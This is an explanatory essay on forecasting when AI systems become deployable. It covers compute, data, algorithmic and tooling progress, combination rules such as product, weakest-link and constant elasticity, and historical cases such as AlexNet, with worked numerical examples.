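# How joint advances in AI components determine when systems become deployable

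## Components, capabilities and deployment thresholds

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve because several components improve at the same time. Developers buy more computing power, collect more and better training data, find more efficient algorithms, and write better software around the finished model. Each component grows at its own rate. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that developers train on very large collections of text to predict text, then adapt to answer questions, write code or do office work.

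It is an open question whether growth in the components predicts when a system becomes good, reliable and cheap enough to deploy. Models can improve on published tests for years without any firm using them for a particular job, and then a modest further improvement can be enough for firms to start.

### The four components

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication. The total equals the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and the length of the training run. It also equals the money spent on chip time multiplied by the hardware's price-performance, meaning the operations that one dollar buys. If a developer spends $50 million and each dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, the run comes to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling the budget doubles that figure,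 and so does waiting for chips that do twice as much per dollar. A rise in training compute can therefore reflect an engineering advance or a greater willingness to spend.

Published compute figures differ in what they include. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes it for use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. *AI in 2030*, a trend report from the research group Epoch AI, notes that recent models rely increasingly on post-training, so figures that count only pretraining leave out a growing share of training compute. Running the finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. This mainly affects what the system costs to run, although many recent models also give better answers when they use more of it.

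The amount of training data is measured in tokens, the short pieces into which a program cuts text before training. Tokens are easy to count, but the count can mislead. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers and generated trillions of tokens of further training material from them. Data quality has no unit, so researchers usually judge it indirectly, by training similar models on two datasets and comparing the scores, or by working out how much compute the better dataset saves.

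Algorithmic progress is also usually measured by the compute it saves. Algorithms here include the whole training recipe, such as the model's architecture and how a developer divides a compute budget between a larger model and more data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute budget needed for a given level of performance. If an old recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs a quarter of that, the new recipe is four times as efficient. Developers tend to change their recipe and their data together, so comparing two finished models cannot separate the effects. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI therefore prefers the term "software progress" for the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data.

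Tooling is the software around a model that lets it act. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts improvements to trained models into five types. Four count as tooling here: giving the model a tool such as a web browser, changing the prompt, organising several copies of the model into an agent that works through a task, and generating many solutions and picking one. The fifth, better data for further training, belongs under data. To measure the effect of tooling, a tester keeps the model fixed, changes the software and compares the scores. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, did this when it changed testing frameworks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the same tasks under the old and new frameworks. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly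 higher under the old one. A published score therefore depends on both the model and its tooling.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Improvements measured in dollars, tokens and test scores cannot be added together, so researchers convert them into training compute. To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, Davidson and colleagues record the score of a model trained with compute C and the higher score of the same model with the improvement added. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′ divided by C.

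Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a mathematics test, and 55% with a calculator. If the model would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach 55% without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5. This figure applies only to that test, because five times the training compute would probably also make the model better at many things a calculator doesn't help with, such as French.

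Training the larger model just to find C′ would be expensive, so Davidson and colleagues mostly estimate lower bounds by finding an existing larger model that the smaller, improved one already beats. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain on those tests above 20. The two models differ in more than their tools, so such estimates are rough.

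Effective compute applies the same conversion to a whole field over a period of years. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress since a reference date. If developers in 2026 need a tenth of the compute they would have needed in 2023 for the same capability, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2023 terms. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI paper that compared the compute used to train 2018 models with the compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models to match them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) added effective parameters and effective data, since better algorithms can have the same effect as a bigger model or dataset.

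Nobody built the gigantic 2012 model in that comparison, so effective compute always rests on an extrapolation. It also assumes that software progress multiplies every compute budget by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) drops this assumption and writes the gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. If f(C) varies with C, the gain is scale-dependent. For example, an algorithm might have a gain of 4 when the old method uses 10²² FLOP and 20 when it uses 10²⁴. A developer who moved from the smaller budget to the larger would record a fivefold rise in algorithmic efficiency without inventing anything. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent would then misstate where the progress came from.

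### Measuring what a system can do

The choice of capability measure affects which components appear to matter. Pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, is the measure closest to the training process. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses text, and as useful for forecasting the model's strength at that stage. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a system can become much more useful at work with no change in its pretraining loss. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, resemble real work more closely, but a score of 70% on one has no clear relation to 70% on another, and models often reach the top of the scale within a few years.

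The time horizon is an attempt at a lasting scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks such as picking out a file by its name (three seconds) and speeding up a financial testing program (eight hours). They then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

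Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each agent has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the probability on the same curve is 80%.

The two horizons differ because success declines gradually as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation, which assumes that a long task is a chain of steps, that failing any step fails the task, and that the risk of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of a certain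 length would then succeed about 51% of the time (0.8³) on tasks three times as long. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Later fits, which *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reviews, suggest that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The paper adds that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if the risk within each task never changed. Results in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* give some sign of such a mixture. On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent's failures fall at random, a person has to check every result, but if they cluster on recognisable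 kinds of task, a firm can give the agent the other kinds.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people; agents usually finish much faster. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the material, so the comparison is with a freelancer or a new hire. The horizon also depends on the set of tasks, which are mostly in software. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the method, puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

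### The deployment threshold

A system reaches the deployment threshold for a task when it meets four conditions at once: it can do the task, it does so reliably enough, it costs less than the alternative (usually a person or an older program), and it fits the surrounding work, including the rules that govern it. Epoch AI has a similar list of reliability, integration into a workflow, cost and specialist data. Specialist data falls under the first condition here, because a system that has had no exposure to a trade's documents may be unable to handle them.

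The reliability a task requires depends on how much damage a mistake does and how easily someone can catch it. METR considers reliability of 98% or more necessary for some tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot, far above the levels at which time horizons are quoted. Such high reliability is also hard to test. To estimate a time horizon at 99% reliability, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to fall short.

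Besides the cost of running the model, a firm pays to reorganise its work around the system and to have people check the output and repair failures. These labour costs may not fall in proportion to the number of failures. METR expects that a system needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, making each intervention take longer.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month. A clerk spends five minutes comparing each one with the original order and entering the payment, which costs $3 at $36 an hour. The clerks get one invoice in 200 wrong. A vendor offers an AI system that handles every invoice format the company receives and gets one in 250 wrong. It costs 20 cents an invoice to run and passes one invoice in ten to a clerk, which adds an average of 30 cents. The system can therefore do the job slightly more reliably than the clerks, for 50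 cents an invoice instead of $3.

The company's auditors, however, require a named employee to compare each invoice with the order before any money leaves the account. This takes the clerk the same five minutes as before and brings the cost to $3.20. The system meets three conditions but fails the fourth, which eliminates the saving. A more accurate model would not help, because the employee would still have to check each invoice. A better record of how the system matched each invoice might help if the auditors accepted it in place of the second check. Changing the rule might also help, without any technical improvement. Another company with the same invoices but no such rule could adopt the system immediately, so the threshold depends on the workplace as well as on the system and the task.

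The other conditions can also determine whether the system is deployable. If there were no audit rule but the error rate were one in 30, the same system would send out more than 300 wrong payments a month. Few finance departments would accept that, however low the running cost.

### The two links

Forecasting deployment from components requires two predictions. The first, from components to capability, is how well a system will score on a stated measure, given its compute, data, algorithms and tooling. Training experiments and statistics on past models provide evidence for this prediction. The second, from capability to use, is whether a system with that score will meet all four conditions for a particular task in a particular place. Evidence for the second has to come from deployed systems, or from trials that closely resemble deployment.

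Epoch AI separates two questions about how capability leads to use: how progress on benchmarks relates to progress in real-world capability, and when that capability is deployed. Good evidence on how compute raises benchmark scores doesn't answer either question. For the company with the invoices, even a perfect forecast of the system's error rate would not have predicted the adoption date, because that date depended on the auditors.

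## How parts combine: products, weakest links and chains

To estimate from component growth when a system will become deployable, a forecaster needs a growth rate for each component and a rule for how the components combine. The same growth rates give different dates under different rules. The choice of rule matters even more for predicting what would happen if one component sped up or stalled.

### The product rule

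The simplest rule is multiplication. If training compute grows by a factor of c each year and software efficiency by a factor of s, effective compute grows by c × s. For a threshold that lies a factor of R above today's level, the time to cross is

T = ln R / (ln c + ln s)

Suppose a hypothetical threshold requires 1,000 times more effective compute, which is the product of training compute and software efficiency. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches the threshold in ln 1000 / ln 12, or about 2.8 years.

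If compute growth falls to twofold a year but software progress continues at the same rate, effective compute grows sixfold a year and crossing takes 3.9 years, 1.1 years longer than without the slowdown. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute, and some forecasts assume that software progress slows when compute growth does. If software's logarithmic growth rate also halves, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold a year (the square root of 3) and crossing takes 5.6 years, a delay of 2.8 years.

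Because the formula uses logarithms, errors in the estimated threshold matter little when growth is fast. In the twelvefold case, a threshold ten times higher than expected adds about 11 months. The same error is serious when growth is slow. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, models an economy in which total AI compute grows by about 22% a year. In the model, computers can take over all mental work once compute has risen tenfold, which takes 11.5 years, and all physical work once it has risen 100-million-fold, which takes 92 years. These thresholds are rough guesses, but at that growth rate each further factor of ten adds 11.5 years, whatever the starting point.

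### The weakest-link rule

When components multiply, a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of another, but under the weakest-link rule it can't. The system then crosses the threshold only when every component has met its own requirement, so its crossing date is the latest of the dates on which the components meet theirs.

Suppose the system in the example also needs 16 times as much specialist data, and the supply doubles every year. The data takes four years to arrive. Effective compute is sufficient after 2.8 years, but the crossing date is now four years, and faster compute growth would not bring it forward. Slower compute growth may not delay it either. If compute only doubles each year and software progress is unaffected, effective compute is sufficient after 3.9 years, just before the data arrives. If software progress slows as well, effective compute takes 5.6 years and becomes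 the bottleneck. A forecaster who had seen compute growth vary for years without affecting the date could easily miss the point at which it began to matter.

The requirements can also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human research labour, several uses of compute and high-quality data as possible bottlenecks on AI progress. It also cites an argument that most algorithmic progress lets systems do more with the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. If better algorithms cut the data requirement in the example by a third each year, the system would have enough data after 2.5 years, and effective compute would again determine the deployment date.

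The deployment threshold follows the weakest-link rule by definition, since a system has to meet all four conditions at once. Deployment by a given date is therefore less likely than a forecast for one condition suggests. If each condition has a 70% chance of being met by 2029 and the four are independent, the chance that all four are met is 24%. If the conditions tend to be met together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 70%.

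### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists have a formula that covers both rules and everything between them. For two inputs x and y with equal weight, output is

Y = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. If the price of x rises by 1% relative to y, a cost-minimising buyer cuts the ratio of x to y by σ%. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the weakest-link rule, in which Y equals the smaller input. At σ = 1 it becomes √(xy), a product rule that economists call Cobb–Douglas. As σ becomes very large, Y approaches the average of the two inputs. At any finite σ, the inputs are complements in the sense that having more of one makes an increase in the other more valuable. Economists reserve "gross complements" for inputs with σ below 1.

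In the example, x is effective compute and y is data, each as a fraction of its requirement. Compute starts at 1/1000 and data at 1/16, and the system crosses the threshold when Y reaches 1. The table gives the crossing time in years for two growth rates of training compute, assuming software still improves threefold and data doubles each year.

| Elasticity σ | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 8× a year |
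|---|---|---|
| Very large (average) | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 (product) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0 (weakest link) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At the original growth rates, the choice of σ moves the date by about a year. It has a larger effect on how much extra compute helps. Doubling compute's growth factor brings the date forward by half a year at σ = 1, about two months at σ = 0.5 and not at all at σ = 0. Below σ = 1, there is also a limit to how early extra compute can make the date. With σ = 0.5 and unlimited compute, Y is twice the data fraction, so the system cannot cross the threshold before year three, when data reaches half its requirement.

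*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* argues that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate the size of this effect with a model in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because the tasks that people still did would have limited output. The figure depends on the assumed σ and on dates of automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic.

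### Chains of steps

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. An AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-step jobs. At 99% per step it completes 82%, and to complete 90% it needs about 99.5%. Ord's half-life model is the same calculation with minutes in place of steps.

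Steady improvement in the steps can look sudden in the whole job. Suppose the error rate per step halves every year:

| Year | Success per step | Success on a 20-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 36% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 78% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 94% |

A firm that requires a 90% success rate on the whole job cannot use the agent in year 5 but can in year 6, after each step's success rate rises by 0.3 percentage points. Anyone watching only the firm would see no adoption for five years, then adoption in the sixth. But the failure rate for the whole job falls by almost half each year, from 40% in year 3 to 22%, 12% and then 6%, so a forecaster who tracked failures, or tested the steps separately, could have predicted that the agent would soon meet the firm's requirement.

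When inventions need several distinct components, one component can seem almost useless until enough of the others exist. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* derives how many additional products, on average, an inventor can make by having one particular component. With n components, the number of these products that need c components is proportional to the number of ways of choosing c from n, divided by n. Going from 10 components to 20 roughly doubles this number for products with two components and multiplies it by 31 for products with five.

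The 20-step calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but the agent now completes 48% of jobs instead of 36%, because more of its errors fall in the same jobs. In the extreme case where every failed job fails at all 20 steps, it completes 95%. Clustering makes the agent more useful now but makes the remaining gap harder to close. Even if the agent never failed an easy job, it would have to complete 80% of the hard ones to reach 90% overall, which takes about 98.9% success on each hard step.

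Error recovery can raise the success rate more than error clustering does. If a check after each step catches four errors in five and the agent then fixes them, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1% and the job's success rate rises from 36% to 82%, with no change in the underlying model. To reach 90%, the check has to catch about nine errors in ten. Better tooling could bring the crossing of a deployment threshold forward by years. This works only if the checker makes different mistakes from the agent, and a second copy of the same model may approve the same errors that the first copy made.

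### O-ring production and lumpy adoption

Economists were multiplying success rates long before AI agents. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a theory of production after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product takes n tasks, and each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. Apart from the contribution of capital, expected output is

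nB · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

where B is the output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Workers make mistakes independently, and a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. If quality halves in just two tasks, output falls by 75%.

Under the formula, improving one part also helps more when the other parts are better. Raising one step of the 20-step job from 95% to 99% adds 1.5 percentage points to the job's success rate if the other 19 steps are at 95%, and 3.3 points if they are at 99%. In Kremer's theory, this leads firms to group skilled workers together. For AI, it suggests that improving a weak component helps most when all the others are already strong.

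Counting the tasks takes some judgement. Kremer notes that a waiter's work could count as a single task with a quality of 0.97, or as three (order, food and bill) with a quality of about 0.99 each. A job becomes more fragile only when more things can go wrong, not when the same work is split into more tasks on paper.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use the same multiplication to study which tasks a firm automates. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and each machine does its task at a given quality. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Firms may therefore have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly.

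An invented example shows how this can happen. A worker has three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Output is worth $100 times the product of the three qualities. A worker who does all three by hand, spending a third of the day on each, produces $3.70. A machine can do any one of the tasks at a quality of 0.6, and each machine costs $15.

With one machine, the worker splits the day between two tasks, and output is worth $100 × 0.6 × ½ × ½, or $15, which just covers the cost of the machine. With two machines, the worker spends the whole day on the last task, and output is worth $100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or $36, which leaves $6 after the firm pays for both. The firm therefore goes straight from no machines to two. At a quality of 0.55, two machines would leave only 25 cents, so a small improvement in quality, from 0.55 to 0.6, takes the firm from no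 automation to automating two of the three tasks.

Estimates of how much AI will affect an occupation often average over its tasks. This average can mislead because, as Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, AI may affect two occupations with the same average exposure very differently if one has its exposure concentrated in a few tasks and the other has it spread across the whole job.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the order of the steps. In its model, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps and can give any run of consecutive steps to AI. A worker checks only the output of the last step in the run. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole run until it succeeds. Steps fail independently, and AI attempts use no resources except the worker's time for prompting and checking. The probability of success on a step is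 α^d, where α is the AI's general quality and d is the step's difficulty for the AI. The worker's expected time on a run is the time for one check divided by the product of the steps' success probabilities.

In one of their examples, a hard step (d = 11) is followed by an easy one (d = 1). By hand, the steps take 6 and 8 units of time, and checking the easy step takes 4. When AI quality α is below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 units. Above 0.5, it gives the easy step to AI, and the total time falls slowly to about 10.3 units at α = 0.92. From then on, it is faster to give the AI both steps and check once at the end, even though at 0.92 the AI gets the hard step right only about 40% of the time. The total time falls to 4 units at α = 1, so the last 0.08 of quality saves more time than the previous 0.42.

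Failures do little harm in this example because the worker catches every one and trying again takes only the time needed to prompt and check. In Kremer's main model, nobody repairs a mistake, so the product permanently loses some or all of its value. Which assumption fits depends on the job, and it strongly affects how much reliability a firm needs. The assumption made by Demirer and colleagues roughly fits a programmer with good automatic tests. Kremer's fits better for a company sending payments, which may discover a mistake only after the money has gone.

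The order of the steps can also decide whether a firm uses AI at all. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two easy and two hard steps. Doing an easy step by hand takes 8 units. Checking AI's work on it takes 6 units per attempt, and AI succeeds 70% of the time, so the step takes 8.6 units on average. If the easy and hard steps alternate, AI isn't worth using on any of them. If the two easy steps are adjacent, one check covers both, and the pair takes an average of 12.2 units with AI instead of 16 by hand.

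Their data fit this pattern. AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance, and it is more likely to do a given type of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. Workflows with the same share of steps exposed to AI use it less when those steps are scattered. A language model supplied the order of the steps for many occupations, but the patterns also appear in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These are correlations at one stage of adoption, and they don't show sudden changes at firms when they reach the thresholds the theory predicts.

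Learning on the job can also explain uneven gains. In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group may add almost nothing to output, because workers keep doing them for practice. The gain comes when machines can take over the rest.

### Links between components

The rules so far treat each component's growth rate as given. Connections between components can slow that growth, because a change to one part may force changes in others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components whose costs add up to the total. Changing any component affects d components, including itself. An inventor picks a component at random, draws new costs for all d affected components, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

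A draw that lowers the combined cost becomes rarer as the technology improves, and rarer still when many components have to change together. After many attempts t, total cost falls approximately as

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γd = 1, cost halves whenever the cumulative number of attempts doubles. If γd = 3, it falls by about 20%, a typical figure for real technologies. Cutting cost to a tenth takes 10 times as many attempts in the first case and 1,000 times as many in the second. If cumulative attempts double every year, that is 3.3 years against 10. The total number of components has no effect on the long-run exponent.

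When some components have more connections than others, the slowest to improve comes to account for most of the cost. If several components are equally slow, their improvements average out and total cost falls steadily. If only one component is slowest, total cost stays flat for long periods and drops when that component improves. Bottlenecks therefore emerge even though total cost is just the sum of the component costs. In the model, inventors work by blind trial and error on a design whose connections never change, whereas real engineers learn from past attempts and often redesign a product so that its parts affect one another less.

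Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They estimated the number of interactions by counting six words in patents that tend to signal conflicts between parts. The improvement rates had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of this count. This supports the theory, but the count accounts for only about a third of the variation in improvement rates and is an indirect measure of how components fit together.

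### Observations that could separate the rules

Records of past AI progress are poor evidence for choosing between the rules, because the components mostly grew together. If two inputs start at 1 and both rise fourfold, the constant-elasticity formula gives an output of 4 whatever the value of σ. If only one rises fourfold, output is 2.5 under the averaging rule, 2 under the product rule, 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and 1 under the weakest-link rule. Better evidence comes from cases where one input changes and the others don't, such as a chip shortage at a single developer or an experiment that varies compute and data separately. Each input also has to be varied in turn. If adding compute has no effect, compute could be useless or data could be scarce, and only adding data as well would show which.

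Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* how hard it is to estimate σ without such cases. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to study whether AI companies can substitute researchers for compute when developing better algorithms. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a compute bottleneck unlikely.

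But experiments may need to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore put the companies near opposite ends of the table above, depending on the version. Neither estimate is strong, because the researchers had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which in effect holds the number of large experiments constant in the second version.

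In the 20-step job, improving one step from 95% to 99% added more percentage points to the overall success rate when the other steps were better, but the proportional gain was 4.2% either way, as the product rule predicts. The larger percentage-point gain can look like a special interaction between the steps, so researchers need to compare ratios before concluding that two components reinforce each other more than the product rule predicts.

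A firm can test this more directly for an AI agent at work by measuring the success rate at each step, multiplying the rates, and comparing the product with the share of whole jobs the agent completes. If the completion rate is higher than that product, the agent's errors cluster in the same jobs or it recovers from some of them. The firm can tell which by seeing whether jobs with an early error still succeed. If they do, better checking may be enough to reach the threshold.

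## Which component arrived last before past breakthroughs

The components of a famous AI system often date from different years, so its history can suggest which component delayed it. Alexander Wissner-Gross used this approach in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a general-audience essay for the website Edge. For each of six well-known advances, the essay lists a key algorithm and a key dataset, with their ages at the time.

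| Advance | Key algorithm | Age in years | Key dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
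| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects in photographs, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms behind these advances had already been published, and that a lack of large, high-quality datasets delayed the breakthroughs. If so, building datasets might bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

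### Was data the limit?

The dataset is younger than the algorithm in every row, but the essay's dating method makes that likely. It dates each algorithm from the first publication of its ancestor, but sometimes dates a dataset from its latest version. Watson's documents count as one year old because they were updated the year before, although Wikipedia, one of their sources, had existed for ten years. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014, and DeepMind first published its variant of Q-learning in 2013. Dating just those two algorithms by the version the developers used lowers the average algorithm age from 18.2 years to 10.5. Google's translation data has an age of zero because Google gathered it in the year of the breakthrough, and the same would be true of any data a company collects for a project that year.

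In other cases, the algorithm was newer than the data. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971. It relied on attention, a technique central to the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. By those dates, the data was 49 years old and the algorithm was three. But biologists had kept adding structures to the data bank, so the data counts as new under the rule used for Watson's documents.

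All six cases are also successes. The essay doesn't count the datasets that led to no breakthrough, so it can't show that new datasets tend to trigger breakthroughs.

Hardware comes up only in passing. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second on hundreds of custom chips. The grandmaster games mainly guided its openings and are unlikely to explain why it beat Kasparov in 1997 and not in 1987. The Atari "dataset" is a set of game simulators. A program generates its own data by playing in them, so the amount of data depends on how much compute the developers can afford.

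Even where the dataset arrived last, a faster chip or a better algorithm could also have made the advance happen sooner, unless the weakest-link rule applied.

Wissner-Gross thought that, with the right datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for long creative writing, standardised exams and even the Turing test. Language models have since done well at all three, and training on enormous collections of text was essential. But they also used the transformer, which did not exist when the essay appeared, and far more training compute than any system in the table.

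Several of the advances were demonstrations rather than deployments. Deep Blue and Watson won televised or widely watched contests, and a machine that played Atari games met no practical need. The speech result is closer to a product, but its description as human-level is doubtful, because Microsoft researchers did not announce until 2016 that they had matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. The ages in the table therefore measure the time from a component to a demonstration. The time from a demonstration to everyday use can be much longer, as it has been for self-driving cars.

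### AlexNet

Object recognition had an earlier and better-documented turning point. In 2012 a convolutional neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere in it, and later layers combine simple patterns into more complicated ones. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. By that measure, AlexNet's error rate was 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

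*How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) traces convolutional networks back to 1980. But from the early 1990s until 2012, other methods often beat neural networks, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) attributes to weak chips, small datasets and missing training techniques. Researchers at the time considered it very challenging to recognise characters in 60,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels.

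ImageNet appeared in 2009 and grew to 14 million labelled photographs, of which AlexNet's developers used 1.2 million for training. The chips were graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games but also suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained the network on a computer with two NVIDIA cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. Each training run took five to six days, and Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network before it outperformed its competitors.

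Nobody reran 2012 with one component missing, but there is some evidence about each.

The other entries in the ImageNet competition are the closest thing to a test of what the data and chips could do without a neural network. Their teams had the same photographs and could buy the same graphics cards. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes AlexNet as the first neural network in the competition and the first entry with an error rate below 25%. So the dataset and the chips were not enough by themselves. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the algorithm, because teams whose methods gained little from GPUs had less reason to use much compute.

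For compute, the 2018 paper argues that even if the data had been available earlier, weak hardware would have kept neural networks from reaching this level. A rough calculation supports this for the 1990s. Souza and colleagues report that people usually treat NVIDIA's GeForce 256, released in 1999, as the turning point for graphics chips. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, it performed at most 480 million operations a second and could not practically be programmed for anything but games. Krizhevsky's two cards together peaked at about 3 trillion operations a second, roughly 6,600 times as many. At the older chip's speed, a training run of five or six days would have taken about a century. A large cluster of ordinary processors might have done the work sooner, but a student could not have afforded one.

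The evidence on data is less direct. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable parameters, and even with 1.2 million photographs it tended to overfit, memorising its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Its developers reduced this by also training it on altered copies of the photographs and by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With far fewer photographs, overfitting would have been worse, and the developers would probably have needed a smaller network.

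The developers ran one true removal experiment, on the network's design. Removing any of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held no more than 1% of the parameters. The developers also expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve the results. This fits the product rule better than a strict weakest-link rule.

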